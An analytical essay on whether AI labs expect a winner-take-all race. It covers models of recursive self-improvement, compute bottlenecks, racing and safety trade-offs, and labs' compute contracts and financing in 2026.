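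In Tadepalli's model, the range of research tasks AI can do must also grow quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will slow overall progress. Recent progress meets this condition by a wider margin than the first. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training.

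In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different method and reach a more sceptical result. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived in early 2025. To get even that figure, they took at face value the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, though they think it is an overestimate.

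Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is rising. They published in September 2026, before Anthropic determined that its research had met the company's threshold for doubling the pace of progress. The two findings can both be true, because AI could double the pace once without each gain being large enough to produce the next. The difference matters a great deal for the race, because a self-sustaining acceleration keeps widening the capability gap for as long as it lasts, while a single doubling does not.

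### Compute as a limit

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments need compute. A lab that suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips for experiments might find most of them idle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this problem with the constant-elasticity production function, a standard formula in economics. It combines a lab's research compute *K* and its research labour *L*, human or AI, into its effective research effort *F*:

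*F* = [γ*K*ʳ + (1 − γ)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. (At σ = 1 the formula takes a slightly different form.)

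When σ is below one, *r* is negative, so *L*ʳ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the remaining compute term sets a ceiling on research effort. Suppose σ is 0.5, the two weights are equal and the lab starts with one unit of each input. Its effort is then 1, and adding labour alone would raise it towards 2 but never past it. When σ is one or more, there is no ceiling.

The ceiling on research speed is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that research could go at most about six times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The limit rises to 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91. These figures give compute and labour equal weight. If σ were 0.5 and compute already made up 80 per cent of research costs, unlimited labour would speed up research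 by only 25 per cent.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from four labs' spending on compute and staff. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, fewer than 30 yearly observations in all. Over these years compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs used far more of it per employee. From this they estimate that σ is 2.58, which means that labs can easily substitute compute and staff for each other and that compute would not cap the speed-up.

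They then repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even as chips got cheaper. The labs kept spending on these experiments anyway, as would be expected if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

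The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every lab in every year, so the near-zero estimate depends on an input that never varies. The high estimate is fragile too. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just below the value at which a ceiling appears. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and others that calls these findings inconclusive.

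Forethought gives several reasons to expect the bottleneck to be mild. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. Estimates from factories measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought still gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

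If compute sets the pace, the lab with the most compute has the advantage, whether or not it was first. In the example where compute limits both labs to twice the old speed, the leader is 12 months ahead when the rival crosses the threshold. A rival with twice as much research compute could then work at four times the old speed and catch up six months later. Similarly, the follower in Gan's model catches a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if the two have equal compute. Being first would then help mainly by bringing in revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback loop to run more slowly than the one through better algorithms.

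### From a technical lead to most of the value

The price a leader can charge depends on how much better its model does customers' work than the next best model, not on how many months ahead its research is. If the leader's model does a job worth $100, and a rival's model does $80 worth of it for $5, the leader cannot charge more than $25. On routine work that both models do well, it can charge little more than the rival does. Fast followers can therefore hold down the leader's profits without catching up.

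A lead in AI research may also not carry over to other work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models get good at what they can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet holds vast amounts of the work itself, while for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. An isolated lab could keep improving on its own tests without its models learning to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease. For that, it would have to put them to work in the economy and collect the results.

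Reed concedes that this is partly a guess. The argument is weakest against an AI that learns unfamiliar work from very little experience, as capable people do. Reed doubts that an isolated lab could tell whether it had built such an AI, but a lab could learn a good deal by testing it on tasks kept out of its training. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms without a matching rise in economic output. Yet they warn that if progress accelerates, small technical gaps between firms could become large gaps in power.

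The leader will stay well ahead only if its research speeds up a great deal and stays fast, rivals are slow to copy it, and none of them has much more compute. To capture most of the value, the leader also needs to be better at work that customers pay for, and to profit from that without helping rivals catch up. Selling access to the best model brings in money and practical experience, but it lets fast followers use and distil the model. Keeping the model internal protects the lead but gives up that money and experience. The leader could instead sell what the model produces, such as drugs or software. Reed suggests that labs may take over industries one by one in this way, but that would be slow, and their technical lead would have to last long enough.

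## What a lab that expected a decisive race would do

A lab that expects whoever automates research first to stay ahead still has to decide how much to give up to be first. Compute used for research cannot serve customers, and hurried research may be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for labs that have already automated machine-learning engineering and are racing through the takeoff period. The model assumes the first link of the winner-take-all claim, that AI will automate AI research. It represents each of the other links with a parameter: how long takeoff lasts, how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and how much of the value goes to the winner.

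### How a lab chooses its speed

Each lab in the model puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety research and a fraction *x*, its research share, into developing stronger models. Customers get the rest. The lab picks *x* once and keeps to it. Its capability *F* rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

*K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. The term φ(*F*) represents recursive self-improvement, in which a more capable model does research faster on the same chips. This term rises tenfold over the takeoff period. A lab that puts half its compute into research finishes in 18 months, including 15 months for the first half of the capability scale. Halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, partly because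 a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. If lab *n* finishes at date *T*ₙ, its chance of winning is

*p*ₙ = exp(−κ*T*ₙ) / Σ exp(−κ*T*ₘ)

where the sum runs over all the labs. The contest strength κ measures how much a head start matters: each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). At zero the prize is a lottery, and at very high values the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan's baseline is 0.075, which gives a lab a year ahead of two level rivals a 55 per cent chance instead of one in three. Every lab that survives also keeps its ordinary business. The prize is worth three times as much as that business, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser.

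These formulas show how much the choice depends on the third link, a lasting lead. Suppose one lab moves all its customer compute into research while two rivals stay at 50 per cent. It finishes in 14.6 months instead of 18, but its chance of winning rises only from 33 to 39 per cent. If κ were 1, the same move would raise that chance to 94 per cent.

In the model, labs hold back because they fear a catastrophe in which any one lab loses control of its AI and all of them lose everything. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates, so delay can reduce it. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period. If *V* is 1 per cent, an extra month multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.01.

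In the baseline, a month's delay costs a lab 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff: 0.25 per cent because money comes later and 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning get worse. With three labs, each one's research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so *V* has to be three times that cost before the lab gains from waiting. In general, a lab accepts one more month of delay if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

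where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. The right-hand side comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that gave every lab the same research share would leave their odds unchanged and lower the hazard from all of them at once. The industry as a whole would therefore accept the delay at only 0.25 per cent.

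### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

That difference produces very different speeds, as these results from Gan's model show.

| Case, with three labs | Research share | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, baseline | 50% | 18 months |
| Racing, contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months |
| Racing, contest twice as strong | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months |
| Separate choices, prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
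| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the baseline race and 6 per cent under the common rule. By month 69 the lab's compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so even a research share of 0.06 per cent is larger than its entire original stock. The model does not cover who would pay for those chips during nearly six years of very slow progress.

Gan assumed the 50 per cent share and then chose the contest strength that would make racing labs pick it, so finding a real lab at 50 per cent would not confirm the model. The table is more useful for showing how strongly the research share responds to beliefs about the prize. Doubling the contest strength raises the share to the maximum, and so does raising the prize from half to three quarters of the industry's value.

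The research share depends on κ multiplied by π, so it also can't separate the third link from the fourth, that the lead will capture most of the value. A lab that expects a head start to matter a lot for a modest prize could choose the same research share as one that expects it to matter less for a huge prize.

### Takeoff in less than 13 months

The result depends on how long takeoff lasts, so it matters how long labs expect it to last. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, a share of 50 per cent is not an equilibrium at any contest strength, because at least one lab would want to change its share while its rivals kept to 50 per cent.

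Delay lowers the hazard by giving the lab more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but raises it by exposing the lab to dangerous models for longer. With an 18-month takeoff and a 50 per cent research share, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by 10.8 per cent a month and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6 per cent. With a nine-month takeoff, the effect of knowledge is about the same, at 11.0 per cent, but the effect of exposure grows to 6.4 per cent. Gan assumes the same 75 per cent risk of catastrophe however long takeoff lasts, so the risk per month is higher in a short takeoff and delay reduces the hazard by less.

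In the nine-month case, a weaker contest does not restore the balance, even though a lab then loses less by waiting. The value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and falls after that, so the further a lab goes above this share, the less reason it has to hold back. Gan finds that if a lab's rivals stayed at 50 per cent, the lab would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it could.

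Gan also holds the contest strength at 0.075 and changes only the length of takeoff. Labs in Gan's model then put 95 per cent of their compute into research for takeoffs of nine or 12 months, 50 per cent for 18 months, 37 per cent for 24 and 33 per cent for 36. Gan cites median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model that range from nine to 18 months, so takeoff could plausibly fall on either side of the 13-month line.

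A month's head start should improve a lab's odds more when research is faster, which is a second reason to expect more research when takeoff is short. Holding the contest strength fixed therefore probably understates the effect of a short takeoff on research.

A lab at 50 per cent still may not expect a long takeoff, because the result also depends on how likely the lab thinks catastrophe is. With an 18-month takeoff, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, labs go past 50 per cent even when speed does not improve their chance of getting the prize. A lab that thought the risk was that low would race whether it expected one winner or several.

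### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is customer revenue. The sprint described earlier raises a lab's expected winnings by about 9 per cent, before any change in risk, but the lab loses all its customers, and the model leaves out the lost revenue. Gan points out that a lab with this payoff would move all its customer compute into safety research if it could choose its safety share. No company with investors would do that. A real lab could easily hold its research share at 50 per cent because it needs the money, whatever it believes about takeoff.

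Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts what customers lose, and notes that at least 73 per cent of one lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. But in Gan's model a regulator divides a single lab's compute and a deadline represents the lab's rivals, so the model doesn't show how a lab would weigh revenue against winning.

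In the racing model, compute also grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. In reality, labs buy chips with revenue and investors' money, so serving customers today can let them do more research later. This matters most before takeoff, which the model does not cover.

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies are judgements about a scenario. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and says its uncertainty about takeoff speed is high. The direction of Gan's results is therefore more useful than the exact shares or position of the 13-month line.

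### When labs respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs can't slow down to see whether a rival will follow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

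If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on its size. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is the equilibrium. When it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the danger is not. Between these two cut-offs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

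Raising β to 1.5 lowers the first cut-off to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. Stronger rivalry therefore widens the range in which the firms could agree to hold back, because progress that both make benefits each of them little. In Gan's model, by contrast, stronger rivalry only makes labs move faster. A lab that expects a single winner might therefore race or seek an agreement to hold back, depending on whether it thinks its rivals would keep to it.

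A truce is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A lab that planned to win this way would keep its strongest model internal and reveal little about it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race forever, although each would stop if it knew the other had. They may also race forever if each thinks the other may be a firm that never stops. Firms can therefore race because they distrust each other,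 as well as because they believe the prize is enormous.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race once a market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching human-level general AI has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar range of values for AI in which players build it for fear of being beaten, although it isn't worth building. This range widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because a worse catastrophe raises the value AI must have to be worth building but does not change the value at which fear of being beaten makes a player move.

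### Predictions for each kind of behaviour

The models are mainly about speed, so predictions about hiring, pricing and products need some ordinary commercial reasoning, as do predictions about a fast takeoff with several winners. Taken literally, Gan's model has labs almost stop research when speed doesn't affect the prize, but a real lab that did this would lose its customers to competitors with better AI models.

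Most of these choices depend on how long the lab expects the current market to last. A customer who brings in $1 of profit a month is worth $36 over three years, so it makes sense to lose $20 to win them. If takeoff will upend the market in a year, the customer is worth only $12 and the same offer loses money, unless the customer is likely to stay afterwards. The same reasoning applies to hiring a junior researcher who needs three years of training, or building a data centre that opens in 2030.

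How much risk a lab will take depends partly on how many winners it expects. If it thinks second place is worth little, it might sign contracts that would bankrupt it if takeoff came late, because going bankrupt would not be much worse than losing.

The same beliefs affect whether a lab would slow down alone. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. A lab that expected a decisive race would refuse to slow down alone, but it could gain from a rule that bound every lab. The White House accord of September 2026 is not such a rule, because it does not limit research shares.

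Other behaviour reveals little about what labs believe, because they would do it whatever they expected from the race. Heavy spending on data centres is the obvious example. Sarma and colleagues give a further reason to discount it, which is that the few companies with this much capital may have few other investments as attractive. High pay for the best researchers also reveals little, since a better next model is valuable in any of these futures.

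These differences should grow as takeoff approaches. A lab that expects one winner but thinks takeoff is five years away needs revenue, and will look much like an ordinary software company until then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. A lab that agrees with them has less reason to look ordinary, and its contracts and hiring should already reflect its expectation of a single winner.

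In the table, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow one lasts several years. "Yes" in the last column means that the behaviour is not evidence for any one of the three beliefs over the others.

| Behaviour | Fast takeoff, one winner | Fast takeoff, several winners | Slow takeoff | Same under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on data centres | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy | Yes |
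| Compute commitments | Pays extra for early delivery and risks bankruptcy | Pays extra for early delivery but can survive a late takeoff | Follow expected sales over many years | No |
| Research share | Rises towards the most the lab can finance | High enough to stay in the leading group | Depends on what the next model should earn | No |
| Pay for top researchers | Very high | Very high | Very high | Yes |
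| Other hiring | Little beyond research and computing | Sales and support staff too | Sales, support and juniors who need years of training | No |
| Prices of models that rivals can match | Fall with costs | Fall with costs | Fall with costs | Yes |
| Selling at a loss to win customers | Rare | Only if customers should stay after takeoff | Common | No |
| Access to the best model | Internal first; rivals get it late or never | On sale soon, with measures against distillation | On sale soon | No |
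| Range of products | Narrow: products that raise cash or help research | Wider, where customers are likely to stay | Broad | No |
| Safety testing before release | Enough for customers and regulators | Enough for customers and regulators | Enough for customers and regulators | Yes |
| Slowing down for safety | Only if rivals must do the same | Sometimes alone, since a short delay costs less | Alone, when a particular model needs it | No |

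## Spending on data centres and how it is paid for

Heavy spending on data centres reveals little about what a lab expects, so it is more useful to look at how much the lab owes under its contracts, when it has to pay and how easily it can get out.

### The companies that build the data centres

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do much of the building. In February 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for the year and Meta up to $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Alphabet then expected to spend up to $185 billion. It has since raised that to $205 billion and promised another large increase in 2027, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Together, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet plan to spend up to $540 billion. Microsoft's spending fell short of $50 billion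 in its October results because chips it rents from other companies arrived late, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

These four companies can cut their spending plans, and they have other uses for the chips. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 per cent in a year, and its customers have signed contracts for more than $500 billion of future services. Some of the customers are the labs. Anthropic's minimum order from Amazon equals about 19 per cent of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Adding the labs' commitments to the cloud companies' spending would therefore count some of the same data centres twice.

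Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at a summit at UC Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis". He admitted that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", and warned of an "air pocket" in which companies spend the money and the revenue never comes. Alphabet's accounts partly support him. In one quarter it spent $44.9 billion on capital projects, about twice as much as a year earlier, and for the first time its operations brought in less cash than it invested. The shortfall was about $5.9 billion.

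Sekhon's remark is unusually good evidence because the admission about revenue was awkward for his employer. However, any company with $500 billion of orders to fill has to build before its customers pay, so it could have one quarter of negative cash flow without believing in self-improving AI. Sekhon also didn't claim that Google would keep a lead.

### What the labs have signed

The labs mostly rent their compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third among the buyers, with $70.9 billion.

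Anthropic's total depends on the version of its filing and on what is counted. The first version, in October, left the total blank, so readers added up the parts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and $900.9 billion on 10 November. AIStockWire's figure is lower mainly because it leaves out data-centre leases.

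The $900.9 billion is spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. These are the main contracts:

| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
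|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |
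| Landlords, for leases that had not started by 30 September | About $451.2 billion | To 2045 at the latest | Some leases allow termination or depend on financing and permits |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimums that it has to pay for even if it uses less. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, and found no other buyer with a contract of that kind.

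The SpaceX deal's headline figure of $120.5 billion is almost as large, but the deal commits Anthropic to much less. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027. At the full price of $3.1 billion a month, it would have paid less than $19 billion for the six months from December through May.

SpaceX can cancel on the same terms. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that it could do so when compute was scarce and then charge two or three times as much, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Elon Musk replied that the clause also carries a risk for SpaceX, which would lose income if compute became cheap. A lab that expected takeoff in 2027 or 2028 should dislike this clause, since it could lose the chips when it most needed them. But Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term, so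 the clause is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI's figures have changed more. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate plan. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a private presentation in July gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Spread evenly, these come to about $175 billion, $120 billion and $171 billion a year, so by July OpenAI was planning to spend at nearly its original pace. The July figure includes infrastructure as well as compute, which may explain part of the increase since February.

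Much less is known about how firmly OpenAI is committed to its contracts. The largest are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Oracle contract would last about five years. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and its suppliers have not disclosed whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. It can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

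Less binding commitments have already shrunk. The chip maker Nvidia planned in a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts are now similar in size relative to revenue, although Amodei suggested in February that some rivals were signing enormous deals without understanding the risk. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year, so AIStockWire's total for its contracts equals about ten years of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, which would make its total nearly 15 years of revenue. But Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI does not. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors who adjusted for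 this difference put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, which would make its total about ten years of revenue as well.

xAI is in a different position because its parent company owns data centres and rents them out. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and leases capacity that xAI's Grok models don't yet use. It had trouble linking one site, Colossus 1, to its other data centres, which is part of why it rented the site to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Google also pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, as Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reported.

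### Patel's challenge to Amodei

In the February interview, Patel argued that the value of the technology justified a larger order. He said a system that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei replied that customers would take time to put the technology to use. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly as many as five. Even if AI discovered cures for every disease, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them. He pointed out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that the world still hasn't eradicated polio after some 50 years with a vaccine. Large companies also adopt even easy software months later than start-ups do, because their lawyers and security teams have to approve it.

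Amodei gave Anthropic as an example. Its revenue had grown tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order most of its compute for 2027 before knowing whether the revenue would come. To match the forecast, it would have to commit to $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that would save the company from bankruptcy.

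The $800 billion case is the weakest part of his argument. A company whose sales had grown eightyfold in two years could probably borrow or raise the missing $200 billion. His other cases are much stronger. Revenue would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and only $100 billion if the growth came a year late. No lender would cover the resulting gap of $750 billion or more every year.

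Patel objected that the lab would not have to wait for customers, because it could put its geniuses to work on start-ups or on AI research, where Amodei expected the gains to reinforce each other. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be "some gain", but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

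Patel then argued that even if the geniuses took three years to arrive, the latest date in Amodei's forecast, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied that the whole industry was heading for something like that. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling the amount each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel pointed out that this was the total for the industry, and guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said that was too low but gave no figure.

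Patel concluded that Anthropic's purchases made sense but would also suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei said he did not hold that view and found it hard to imagine the industry not having trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

Amodei could be cautious whether or not he was confident in his forecast, but his question about $300 billion reveals more about what he believes. If he thought that whoever had the most research compute would win for good, a threefold difference would matter a great deal. He treated it as a modest advantage that was not worth risking the company for. This fits his expectation that three or four firms will survive, and suggests that he meant it and wasn't just avoiding the word "monopoly".

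### How much compute to order

Economists have a standard way to analyse this kind of choice, called the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Let *U* be the cost of each copy too few, which is the profit lost on a missed sale, and *O* the cost of each copy too many. If *F* is the chance that demand falls short of the order, one more copy is worth buying as long as (1 − *F*)*U* is greater than *F* × *O*. The seller should therefore keep ordering until

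*F* = *U*/(*U* + *O*)

If a lab loses 2 for each unit of compute it lacks and 1 for each unit it cannot use, it should buy until there is a 2/3 (67 per cent) chance that it has enough to meet demand. If having too little compute could also make it lose the race, and this adds 10 to the loss for each missing unit, the target rises to 12/13 (92 per cent).

That makes a bigger difference to the order than it may seem, because demand for AI could be extremely high. As an invented example, suppose the lab's middle forecast is that it will need $250 billion of compute a year, with a one-in-ten chance that it will need more than $1 trillion and the same chance that it will need less than $62.5 billion. If demand follows a lognormal distribution, these are the orders it should place:

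| Case | Cost of too little | Cost of too much | Target | Order per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | 2 | 1 | 67% | $400 billion |
| Too little may also lose the race | 12 | 1 | 92% | $1,170 billion |
| Too much may also mean bankruptcy | 12 | 11 | 52% | $265 billion |
| Bankruptcy is far worse than losing | 12 | 108 | 10% | $62.5 billion |

The fear of losing the race almost triples the order. If the fear of bankruptcy adds 10 to the other side of the calculation, the order falls below that of the ordinary business. An outsider who saw a lab order $265 billion could easily conclude that it didn't care about the race, when its fears of losing and of bankruptcy were both large and nearly cancelled out.

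The rule assumes that each extra unit of surplus or shortage adds the same cost. In practice, a small surplus of compute only wastes money, while one too large for the lab's cash and credit bankrupts it. A lab with more cash can therefore order more, even if its beliefs stay the same. The rule can also account for Patel's point about research. If using unsold compute to improve the lab's models recovers half the cost, *O* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the target for the ordinary business rises from 67 to 80 per cent. A lab that expects quick gains from self-improvement should value that spare compute highly, so it should order more even if it doesn't fear losing the race.

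In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. This is better understood as a test of whether the company would survive than as the size of its compute order. Ordering only enough for that scenario would imply that Anthropic considers too much compute nine times as costly as too little. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. With that margin it could buy about twice the compute that weak demand would normally justify and still cover the compute bill, though little else. So Anthropic probably aims well above the 10th percentile, but still far below the 92nd.

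Demand turned out to be high, and Anthropic ran short of compute. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than similar compute bought years ahead. This spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations were the main reasons that a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss in the third. A lab in a fast takeoff would pay extra for early delivery, but so would a company with customers waiting, and Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47 per cent in three months.

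Anthropic's later commitments are also much smaller than the one Amodei refused to make. After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, they average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. That is less than twice the company's current revenue and about an eighth of the $1 trillion a year that he said would be reckless.

### Debt and other people's money

Anthropic has an unusual amount of cash for a company with such large expenses. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so its years of losses and training runs had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and could also draw on $14.8 billion of credit.

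If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and stayed at $68 billion a year, it would take in roughly $290 billion by the end of 2030. Adding its cash and the $81 billion raised in its November share sale gives about $500 billion, against compute commitments of $452 billion. Anthropic could pay for the compute, but the remaining money would cover only about half of its other costs, including staff, at the third-quarter rate. The company would be in trouble but might survive by cutting costs or renegotiating. A lab staking everything on an early takeoff would have left itself much less room to survive a halt in growth.

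Revenue might also fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes much of this money however little compute it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, and its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone are more than 25 times that. Anthropic has been offering customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, which would reduce the mismatch. A company that expected takeoff to upend its market within a year or two would gain less from these contracts than one that expected to be serving the same customers in 2030.

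Some of the money comes from the companies that sell Anthropic its compute. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's loans carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic might not receive this money if its revenue fell short, which is when it would need it.

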